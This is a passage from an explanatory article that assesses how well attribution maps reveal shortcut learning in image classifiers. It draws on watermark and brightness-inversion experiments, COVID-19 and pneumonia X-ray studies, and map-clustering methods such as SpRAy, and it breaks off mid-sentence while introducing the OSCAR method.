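Deconvolution is the predecessor of Guided Backpropagation, and the last two rows are variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Other researchers had used the same LRP-αβ settings to find a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The Laplace filter, an edge detector, gave the watermark 1.79, and the raw image, treated as a map, gave it 1.40. With the watermark removed, nearly all the values fell to between 1.0 and 1.2.

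They then calculated R², the share of the variation in relative importance that a factor explains. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent, depending on the method, while whether the networks were trained on the confounded or the balanced data explained 2 or 3 per cent. The researchers conclude that salience is the main cause.

The 3 per cent figure excludes the third group of networks. With all three groups included, training accounted for 8 to 31 per cent of the variation, so the maps did depend on what the networks had learned. But this dependence was in the wrong direction for detecting shortcuts. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the networks that never saw a watermark would also miss most of the confounded ones.

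The small difference between confounded and balanced networks was statistically significant for every method. However, the test averaged over the five networks in each group and treated the 1,440 images as its sample. It therefore shows that the difference would probably hold for new images, but doesn't show whether it would hold for newly trained networks.

### Did the other networks ignore the watermark?

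A high score is a false alarm only if the network doesn't rely on the watermark. The networks trained without watermarks can't have learned one as a shortcut, but adding watermarks still changed their predictions, so their high scores may be partly faithful. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones. Most watermarks in the confounded images are on dogs, so the further drop there suggests that the watermark tended to push the output towards "cat".

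The balanced networks are a better test. Their AUROC barely differed between the three kinds of test data, so the watermark didn't push their output consistently towards either class. They may still have used its pixels, since part of an animal could be visible through them. A network that subtracts the watermark to recover the fur treats it as a suppressor. The researchers reject this as the main cause of the watermark's high scores, because the scores were even higher for networks that had no chance to learn such a subtraction.

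That reply doesn't show how strongly the balanced networks responded to the watermark. AUROC is calculated over a whole set of images, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The researchers had a watermarked copy of every test image, so they could have reported how much the logit changed between each image and its copy. Without that measurement, we can't distinguish false alarms from faithful scores for features that don't help the network.

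Taking absolute values causes a similar problem. Suppose a watermark has two pixels. In a confounded network they might score +2 and +2 for "dog", and in a balanced network +2 and −2. The total effect is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the average absolute score is 2 in both. The researchers dropped the signs because they wanted a measure of importance for any class, and software often displays maps that way. Their result therefore applies to unsigned maps, and signed ones might have separated the two groups.

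For Integrated Gradients, the signed scores would have contained the answer by construction. Because of completeness, the baseline cancels if we subtract the total for the clean image from the total for the watermarked one:

[S(with) − S(baseline)] − [S(without) − S(baseline)] = S(with) − S(without)

This is exactly how much the watermark changes the logit, but anyone with both images can get the same number by running the network twice, without making a map.

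The study's choice of methods also limits its conclusion. Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε in effect multiply by the input, while Deconvolution and LRP-αβ use modified backward rules. Earlier experiments had already suggested that both kinds of map would keep the image's structure. The study did not test plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, so its title, which attributes "machine learning model explanations" to salience, is broader than its evidence.

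### Turning the brightness scale upside down

The most convincing experiment in *Feature salience* changes how the pictures are encoded but not how they look. Normally 0 stands for black and 1 for white. The researchers reversed this and retrained the networks, which performed almost the same. The confounded networks, for instance, again scored 0.92 on confounded images and fell to 0.78 on balanced ones.

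The maps changed a great deal. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area in all three groups of networks. With Integrated Gradients, that importance fell in the confounded and balanced groups and did not visibly change in the third. A user of these methods would have seen the watermark stand out when the image was stored one way and recede when it was stored the other way, though the networks relied on it about equally in both cases.

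Multiplication by the input explains most of this. Suppose the average gradient has size 1 and the watermark raises a pixel's brightness from 0.4 to 0.8. The pixel's score then rises from 0.4 to 0.8 as well. In the reversed encoding, the watermark lowers the same pixel's value from 0.6 to 0.2, and the score falls with it. The baseline of zeros also changes from a black image to a white one, so the maps measure each pixel's contribution relative to a different image.

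After the reversal, deconvolution still gave the watermarked area more importance than the same area without a watermark. LRP-αβ mostly did too, as did the Laplace filter, which the reversal doesn't affect. So these methods seem to follow edges, while the others mainly follow the stored pixel values.

In a second experiment, the artifact was a change in lightness, which has no edges or location. The researchers took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In a third version, all pictures had the same distribution of lightness. The shortcut was stronger than in the first experiment: the AUROC of the confounded networks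 fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images.

In the confounded data, darkness indicates an animal as reliably as brightness indicates a vehicle. A map that reflected this information should therefore give the lightness values similar importance in dark and bright pictures. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whichever data the networks had been trained on. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave it slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, and only for the confounded networks, which is what a user would want. But this result comes from a single task, and Deconvolution did no better than the other methods on watermarks, so there is little reason to recommend it.

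### Faint signals in brain scans

If attribution methods favor conspicuous features, a method can look accurate simply because the feature it should highlight is conspicuous. *Feature salience* raises this concern about benchmarks that insert artificial lesions into medical images. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added light spots to brain scans and trained networks to tell round spots from irregular ones. They measured the share of each map's highest-scoring pixels that lay in the spots. To see how much of that accuracy required a trained network, they computed the same share for two edge filters and for maps from a network with random weights.

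Such comparisons matter because edge filters can do surprisingly well. Using *XAI-TRIS*, a set of synthetic image tasks with known answers, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) observed that many attribution maps resemble the output of a simple edge filter. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* includes two edge filters in its comparisons because they had beaten more advanced methods on tasks with suppressors.

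Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used about 45,000 unaltered brain scans and trained networks to predict measurements that depend on one known region, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. When they removed the region from the images, the networks could predict almost nothing. They then checked how much of each map's score fell inside the region.

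SmoothGrad, which *Feature salience* did not include, located the regions consistently. LRP often highlighted unrelated parts of the brain and did disproportionately well on the large, high-contrast ventricles, which is consistent with it following contrast. Grad-CAM maps were diffuse and often missed the region. On ordinary photographs, however, LRP and Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad.

SmoothGrad's maps highlighted the region relevant to each measurement, even though the scans looked the same whichever measurement a network predicted. A method that only traced the image would have given similar maps for every task, so this is good evidence that salience doesn't dominate every map.

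Some of LRP's apparent mistakes may also be defensible. A network predicting the brightness of one structure might use the brightness of others to correct for differences between scans, much as the X-ray network used the empty strip. The test with the region removed shows that the network needed that region, but not that it used nothing else. The experiment also didn't include a conspicuous object irrelevant to the prediction, such as a tag, so it doesn't show that SmoothGrad would leave one dark.

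### Edge and centre controls for AI-generated photographs

Another 2026 study, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues), compared maps with controls that use no network. The researchers built a detector of AI-generated product photographs for online reviews. It seemed nearly perfect at first, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9999, but the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the area fell to 0.7254. The detector had largely learned to recognise the file format, an artifact that leaves traces all over an image, so a map has no particular place to highlight.

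The detector was retrained on images that had all gone through the same final compression, then used to make maps for 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region. The control maps were random noise, a blob in the centre of the image, and the output of an edge filter. One test checked whether the highest point of a map lay inside the edited region. Another blurred the map's highest-ranked regions and measured how much further the detector's logit fell than when the blurred regions came from a random map.

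| Map | Highest point inside the edit | Extra fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.075 | (reference) |
| Centre blob | 0.560 | 0.037 |
| Edge filter | 0.650 | 0.015 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.128 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.170 | 0.119 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.098 | 0.006 |

On the first test, the edge filter outperformed every method that could be scored on all 200 photographs, including several that don't use gradients. The edits tended to be near the centre, which also raised the centre blob's score. Someone who judged maps by their overlap with the edits would have concluded that a picture made without the detector was the best explanation of the detector.

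In the blurring test the order was nearly the opposite. The extra falls for the edge filter and the centre blob were too small to distinguish from zero, while those for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were clearly positive. These two maps therefore contained information about the detector beyond edges and location. This is evidence against the strongest reading of *Feature salience*, which is that the network hardly matters.

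The two tests disagree partly because the edited region isn't a reliable ground truth for what the detector uses. The detector flagged only 75 of the 200 photographs as generated, and a faithful map need not highlight an edit that the detector missed.

The blurring test has weaknesses too. Kuturin and colleagues used a blurred image as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, which may have given that method an advantage because the test also used blur. In an earlier run, replacing regions with their average colour instead of blurring them reversed the sign of the result for another family of methods. The results also depended on the detector. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map did demonstrably better than random noise on those photographs.

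### Three comparisons for the engineer

Before interpreting a bright patch over the hospital tag, the engineer can calculate the tag's relative importance in the map and compare it with the value she gets from simpler sources.

An edge filter takes almost no compute to run. If it gives the tag 1.8 and her attribution map gives it 1.9, the bright patch on the map is poor evidence that the network relies on the tag. It isn't evidence against that either, because a network that relied on crisp white letters should also produce a bright patch there. She should also compare the map with the raw image, since some methods follow pixel values more than edges. She could also check the map by storing the image with black and white reversed, but she would have to retrain the network or reverse the values again inside it. If she reverses them inside the network, she must also choose whether the baseline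 stays black.

She should also compare each patient's map with the average of many other patients' maps. If the average fits the joint as well as the patient's own map does, the fit is little evidence about this patient. Researchers have used anatomical templates in a similar way for chest X-rays. This comparison can't rule out that the network uses a tag that is always in the same corner, because the average map would correctly be bright there too.

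The most informative comparison is with networks trained on the same X-rays with the tags removed. She would need several, because retraining alone can change a map considerably, and she should make all the maps from the same tagged images. If these networks' maps highlight the tag just as strongly, the patch in the original map doesn't show that the original network learned a shortcut. She should still check whether adding a tag changes the new networks' predictions, as adding a watermark did for networks trained without one. She can't make this comparison if the company that sold the network won't share its training images, but she can still remove the tag from a patient's X-ray and see whether the arthritis score changes.

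## What have the maps shown in medical networks that took shortcuts?

Some medical networks have learned shortcuts that nobody planted, and most of the well-known cases date from 2018 to 2024. In the most convincing case, attribution maps highlighted visible details, such as letters at the edge of an X-ray, and other tests then showed that the network relied on them. We can't use these cases to estimate how often maps expose shortcuts, because shortcuts that everyone missed were never published.

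### COVID-19 networks that could recognise the source

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and investigated what the networks had learned.

One of their datasets was built in the usual way. Its X-rays without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 images from a single American hospital, and its X-rays with COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 images that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore separated the two classes perfectly. In an article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school,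 Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" and explains that it lets a network recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease.

The other dataset was meant to be safer, with both classes coming from the Valencia region of Spain. But the negative images came from one hospital and the positive images from several, and from different years.

Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from the same sources. They lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images, according to the preprint. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, which surprised DeGrave and colleagues.

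A drop like this can have other causes. Complex networks might be more prone to shortcuts than simple ones, but two simpler models did no better on outside data. The labels might also have meant different things. Patients whose X-rays appear in scientific papers probably had visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The drop remained, so even without maps, shortcuts were the best explanation.

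The maps helped identify the shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, the method behind Gradient SHAP, with the negative training images as baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where radiologists look for COVID-19. The maps also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters or tokens that show which side of the body is left or right, and arrows that appeared only in the images from papers and websites. Other highlighted areas included the image edges, the outline of the heart and the diaphragm. In one positive X-ray, the diaphragm was the only highlighted region.

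The maps also highlighted the shoulders and collarbones in positive images but not in negative ones. The shoulders tended to touch the upper border of the positive images and were slightly lower in the negative ones. This difference came from how technicians positioned the patients, not from the patients' lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues could have suspected the laterality markers without a map, because the average images from each source differed clearly in their markers and borders. But average images can't show whether a network uses those differences. The maps were more useful for the shoulders, because they led the researchers to the hypothesis that they then tested.

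### Swapped markers and moved shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images, to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The GANs made the lungs more or less opaque, and lung opacity is a real sign of COVID-19. They also added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 networks reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes included features those networks used. But because the lungs, markers and borders all changed together, this test can't show which of them mattered.

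To find out, DeGrave and colleagues edited one feature at a time. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 in the positive image (dividing the odds by about 280) and rose by 13.85 in the negative one (multiplying them by about a million).

Any pasted patch might disturb a network just by looking out of place. As a control, DeGrave and colleagues swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and calculated

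p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that had a larger effect than the marker. For the positive image, p was 0.001, which means that no random swap lowered the odds as much as the marker did. For the negative image, p was 0.005, which means that only four of the 1,000 random swaps raised the odds more.

They then moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray to its top corners. The log odds rose by 6.57, multiplying the odds by about 700, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. The map highlighted the shoulders only after the move, so in this example it changed along with the network's response.

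These p-values show that the network responded to the markers and the shoulders themselves, which the maps alone could not establish. But they come from comparing patches within single X-rays, so they don't measure how large the effect is for a typical patient.

### Shortcuts that also work at the next hospital

The test on outside data exposed the problem, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that such tests can miss shortcuts. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and these also worked well on outside images. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can use signs of sex as a shortcut in both. The difference in positioning also appeared in both datasets.

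Some of the performance that survived the outside test may therefore have come from shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure how much of the surviving half came from shortcuts.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had already described a shortcut that could work at almost any hospital in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It would do well at other hospitals that use chest tubes, but could miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who have not been treated yet.

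DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such networks in clinics. Their own study supports this only if "explainable AI" includes edits like the marker swap. The maps alone would have given them a list of bright regions, some in the lungs, but no proof of what the network needed. In the preprint, they also overstate what the maps guarantee, writing that methods like expected gradients provably highlight important pixels and leave unimportant ones dark. This is true of pixels that can never affect the output, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that the maps give no general guarantee about how the output responds to moderate changes in a pixel.

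As for harm, DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these networks was probably rare or nonexistent. But at least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

### Pneumonia and hip fractures

Zech and colleagues had studied a similar problem two years earlier in networks that detect pneumonia. They combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 per cent showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2 per cent did. Mount Sinai therefore had 91 per cent of the X-rays showing pneumonia but 20 per cent of the others. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

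The network scored 0.931 on new images pooled from both hospitals. When it was tested on images from one hospital at a time, so that identifying the hospital couldn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. Overall, 5 per cent of the patients had pneumonia in every set, but the split between the hospitals varied. They tested each network on new images from the same hospitals and on images from a hospital system in Indiana:

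| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did at the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did in Indiana. This is strong evidence, independent of any map, that they used the hospital as a shortcut.

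The maps in the study are for a different network, which Zech and colleagues trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, highlighted the image corners and a metal token that technicians place there to mark the side of the body.

The token stood out partly because Zech and colleagues subtracted the average from each map to show only the most influential regions. Before the subtraction, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in a map each identified the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. Each region also takes in information from the surrounding pixels, so some may have detected the token from a distance. Even so, an engineer who saw only the final maps might have covered the token and wrongly assumed that the network could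 no longer recognise the hospital.

Zech and colleagues also found a possible shortcut within a single hospital by looking through the X-rays themselves. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards with 100 per cent accuracy. The emergency X-rays came from a different manufacturer's machines, and the hospital had stored them with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Pneumonia was less common in the emergency department, so a network could have used these differences to predict it.

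Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, established reliance by changing which patients they tested. Their model detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. They then compared the fracture patients with increasingly similar patients who had no fracture:

- With randomly chosen patients, the AUROC was 0.77.
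- With patients matched for age and sex, it was 0.76.
- With patients also matched for body mass index, pain and recent falls, it was 0.67.
- With patients also matched for hospital variables such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it was 0.52, which is close to guessing.

So the model was detecting circumstances that accompany a fracture, and rarely the fracture itself. Matching only for age and sex would not have revealed this.

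The fracture model was unusually likely to fail in this way. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs to extract features from the hip X-rays, reduced these to ten numbers per image and fitted a simple model to them. The scanner's model was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the fracture model received a lot of information about the scanner and perhaps very little about the bone.

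They ran the same kind of test on an Australian network by Gale and colleagues, which scored 0.99 with both random and matched patients. That network cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, then processed it at a higher resolution. They had fewer variables for matching the Australian patients, so the test was less strict, but the result shows that a network can detect hip fractures without depending on the variables they checked.

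Matching can show that a model depends on the scanner or the urgency of the order, but not which pixels carry that information. A map could help locate those pixels, but only if the scanner's effect on the image is confined to one place.

### Dark corners, tubes and wires

In two other studies, the maps led researchers to suspect problems that they did not test directly. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to tell melanoma from harmless moles in close-up photographs. They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM and with Kernel SHAP, which hides parts of the image and reruns the network.

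Young and colleagues show maps of the same melanoma photograph from two networks, each with an AUROC of 0.85. One network classified it as a melanoma with 99.9 per cent confidence. The other classified it as a harmless mole with 99.6 per cent confidence, and its maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. They conclude that this network had learned to use the corners.

They may be right. Kernel SHAP partly tests reliance, and both kinds of map changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights. But they didn't fill in the corners with skin colour to see whether the prediction changed. The maps were useful here because the AUROC gave no reason to suspect either network. However, most of the maps were hard to interpret, and one Grad-CAM map covered almost the entire mole.

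Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, used better data than earlier COVID-19 studies. They trained ten published types of network on X-rays from 25 British hospitals, and the images of patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same national collection. The best network had an AUROC of 0.78 at hospitals in Leeds that had supplied no training images. Many of the papers that introduced these networks had reported values above 0.90.

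The best network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. More detailed maps also highlighted tubes, heart-monitor wires and annotations, which Harkness and colleagues describe as possible shortcuts. They list Guided Backpropagation among their methods. If it produced the detailed maps, those maps are weak evidence that the network used shortcuts, because Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight sharp edges, such as those of tubes and letters, whether or not the network uses them.

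Harkness and colleagues retrained the best three networks on X-rays cropped to the lungs, which cut out most annotations but left some tubes and wires. They didn't rerun the original network on X-rays with the tubes or annotations removed. The retrained networks did slightly worse in Leeds. Harkness and colleagues think this is because the crop had removed shortcuts, but the loss of useful context could also explain such a small drop. Two of the three did slightly better on a set of Spanish X-rays, but those images were already cropped, which may have given networks trained on crops an advantage.

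Counting the errors revealed another possible shortcut. The best network produced more false positives on X-rays taken with the beam passing from front to back, a projection technicians use when a patient is too ill to get into the standard position. These X-rays made up 83 per cent of the positive training images and 65 per cent of the negative ones. The projection changes how the heart looks, which could explain why the maps highlighted its edges, but a reader who saw only a bright outline around the heart would probably not have thought of the projection. The errors don't prove that the network used a shortcut, since sicker patients may also have lungs that look more like COVID-19.

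### Recorded race

Maps were much less helpful when the information was spread across the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally can't tell from an X-ray. For Black patients, the AUROC was at least 0.98 on chest X-rays from the same source as the training images and above 0.95 on X-rays from other sources.

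Gichoya and colleagues looked for an obvious clue to patients' race and didn't find one. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

*Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of the study, reports that five radiologists examined Grad-CAM maps for randomly chosen cases. The researchers also covered the highlighted regions with rectangles and tested the network again. The AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. Gichoya and colleagues call the maps "non-contributory" because no region consistently explained the predictions. The fall suggests that the highlighted regions contained some of the information. However, DeGrave and colleagues used random patches as a control, and this study reports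 no similar control with random rectangles, so part of the fall may simply reflect damage to the image.

Gichoya and colleagues ran another experiment that explains why the maps helped so little. They divided the X-rays into nine squares and trained new networks with one square removed or with only one square left. Removing any single square made little difference, and in most cases one square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. A faithful map of such a network could be bright almost everywhere or highlight different places in different patients, and an engineer could not tell from either kind of map what to remove.

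None of this shows that a network trained to detect disease relies on race. *Reading Race* kept such a network's learned features fixed and trained only a new final layer to predict race, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients. The features therefore contained information about race, but the original final layer may have given that information little or no weight. In 2024, *Drop the shortcuts* went further and reported that networks can exploit demographic features in medical images when they detect disease.

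Maps were more useful in a later study of heart scans. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, trained networks to tell Black from White patients in magnetic resonance images, with 96 per cent accuracy. They inspected the Grad-CAM maps of all the test images and found the brightest area in the heart in only 6 per cent. It was in other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42 per cent, and on imaging artifacts, such as faint echoes of the skin and fat, in 50 per cent.

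Lee and colleagues then trained new networks on altered images. With images cropped tightly around the heart, accuracy fell to 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50. With only the heart blurred, it was still 91 per cent. These tests are only indirect evidence about the original network, because they used new ones. But if a network can do little better than guess from the heart region alone, the original must have got most of its accuracy from elsewhere, as the maps suggested.

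## Can many maps together show what one map misses?

Lee and colleagues inspected the maps for all their heart scans. Some of the maps highlighted the heart, so someone who looked at only a few could have been misled. Other researchers have developed more elaborate ways of pooling maps over a dataset, to find shortcuts that a person would probably miss when looking at one image at a time.

Some shortcuts are rare. If the hospital tag appeared on 2 per cent of the knee X-rays and the engineer looked at the maps of 30 random ones, there would be about a 55 per cent chance (0.98³⁰) that none had a tag. Other shortcuts are in every image but have no fixed place or visible form, like the signs of race in chest X-rays. For these, even a perfectly faithful map would highlight areas that look ordinary to a person.

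### A horse classifier and a source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image statistically. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, and both had excellent test accuracy. The researchers made maps for both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For horse pictures, the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the pictures had a previously unnoticed tag naming their source.

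When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably, while the neural network's barely changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence of the shortcut than the maps, because *Feature salience* later found that LRP can highlight a watermark even for networks that never saw one in training. Later accounts of the case tend to omit that the classifier with the shortcut was not a neural network.

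### How SpRAy groups maps

To avoid inspecting thousands of maps by hand, Lapuschkin and colleagues devised spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for one class into groups of similar maps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, and cluster the maps on that basis.
4. Estimate how many distinct clusters there are, and show them to a person.

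Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, spell out one version of the third step. The similarity of maps hᵢ and hⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. The similarities form a matrix S, and their row sums form a diagonal matrix D. The eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S then indicate the number of clusters. Suppose two maps are bright over the tag and two over the joint, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The largest jump comes after the second, which suggests two clusters.

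SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures into four clusters. In one, the maps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two were due to the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so software had padded the borders of the photographs. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. After SpRAy revealed it, they changed the padding and found that this strongly affected the network's output. This is better evidence for pooling maps than the horse tag, which they had already found from individual maps.

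### What a person must still decide

Someone has to look at the images in each cluster, work out what they have in common and judge whether the classifier should be using it. The hurdles are a borderline case, since they often appear with horses in photographs but are little help in recognizing a horse in a field. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, warn that an unusual cluster may reflect a medically valid strategy that the network rarely needs, so an expert has to judge it. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, describe software that automates the maps and the clustering and lets people browse the results in a web application, but users still have to make this judgement themselves.

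SpRAy also groups maps by where they are bright, so it works best for artifacts that stay in one place. Pahde and colleagues tested this on a network that detects melanoma in skin photographs. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some of the melanoma images, and clustering the maps revealed it. Clustering didn't reveal the rulers that doctors had laid beside some lesions, because the rulers' positions varied and the maps for those images were scattered among the others. The images with rulers did form a cluster when the researchers used LRP scores for the network's internal units and discarded their locations.

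Pahde and colleagues note that a very common artifact can also be hard to find, because it may not stand out as unusual. This happened in some of their tests with a timestamp they had added to images of the digestive tract. If most of the engineer's images of arthritic knees had a tag, the unusual cluster might be the images without one.

### A test of SpRAy on rare groups

Delzer and Bender tried a more demanding use of SpRAy, labelling every image by whether it contained the shortcut feature. Many methods for correcting a network need such labels. For four of their five tasks, they used only 1,000 images for training and validation, and made the shortcut fail for 2 per cent of the images in one or both classes, so each group of exceptions had just ten images. For the fifth task, they used an unaltered set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles.

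The table gives the percentage of correct labels in the group that SpRAy labelled worst:

| Task | Shortcut | Exceptions in both classes | Exceptions in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 81.8 | 98.4 |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital's colour cast | 72.7 (other class unusable) | 64.5 |
| Maturity of follicles | Size of the follicle | 63.4 | (same dataset) |
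| Smiling | Boldness of a watermark | 20.0 | no usable labels |
| Blond hair | Gender | no usable labels | no usable labels |

The 20 per cent refers to unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 images in this group, but only 6 belonged there. Every image here had a watermark and only its boldness varied, which may explain why SpRAy did worse with watermarks than in the horse case.

Even these labels took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots of the maps. They also tuned many settings and doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have got the same results.

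Sometimes the maps clustered by a different feature. In the tissue slides, they clustered by a black bar that covered part of a few images, and in the blond-hair task, by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they wanted labels for the colour cast and for gender. But both features happened to correlate with the class in their small samples, so finding them might have helped an engineer searching for unknown shortcuts. The study is strong evidence against using SpRAy to label a whole dataset, but weaker evidence against using it to discover shortcuts, since that may take only a few images in a clear cluster.

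Delzer and Bender also compared five ways of correcting the networks. Four need labels for the shortcut. The fifth, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), edits images to change the network's prediction, has a teacher check whether the class has really changed, and retrains the network on the edits that changed the prediction but not the class. CFKD achieved the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine cases, even when the other methods had the true labels. In one version of the squares task, it raised this accuracy from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent, while the next best method reached 79.6. Poor labels could make a correction harmful. For the follicles, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 72.5 to 79.8 per cent with true labels but lowered it to 68.8 with labels from SpRAy.

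However, CFKD had help from a teacher network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors.

### Averaging over named parts

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) combines maps by the names of image parts, so an artifact that appears in different places across images isn't split into several clusters. A separate segmentation model outlines parts such as "mane", "hooves" and "watermark". The method records the average attribution score for each part in a segment attribution table, then combines the tables for many images. Positive and negative scores within a part can cancel because the method takes the absolute value only after averaging.

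They tested the tables on networks trained to tell horses from zebras, after adding watermarks in random corners of varying shares of the zebra training images. The watermark clearly stood out in the tables once 15 per cent of the zebra training images had one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25 per cent, on test images both with and without watermarks. All the tables came from the same watermarked test images, so the differences between them must come from the networks, not from the watermark's sharp edges.

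This shows that pooled maps can be more sensitive than accuracy, but accuracy is a coarse measure of reliance. Hinns and Martens had each test image with and without a watermark, so they could have measured how much the watermark changed the logit, which might have revealed the shortcut just as early. They also set the segmentation model to detect watermarks. An artifact that nobody names, or that the segmentation model fails to outline, won't get its own row in the table.

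### Comparing three networks

A diffuse shortcut has no outline to name. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, approach such shortcuts by comparing networks. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a network relies on signs of a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex:

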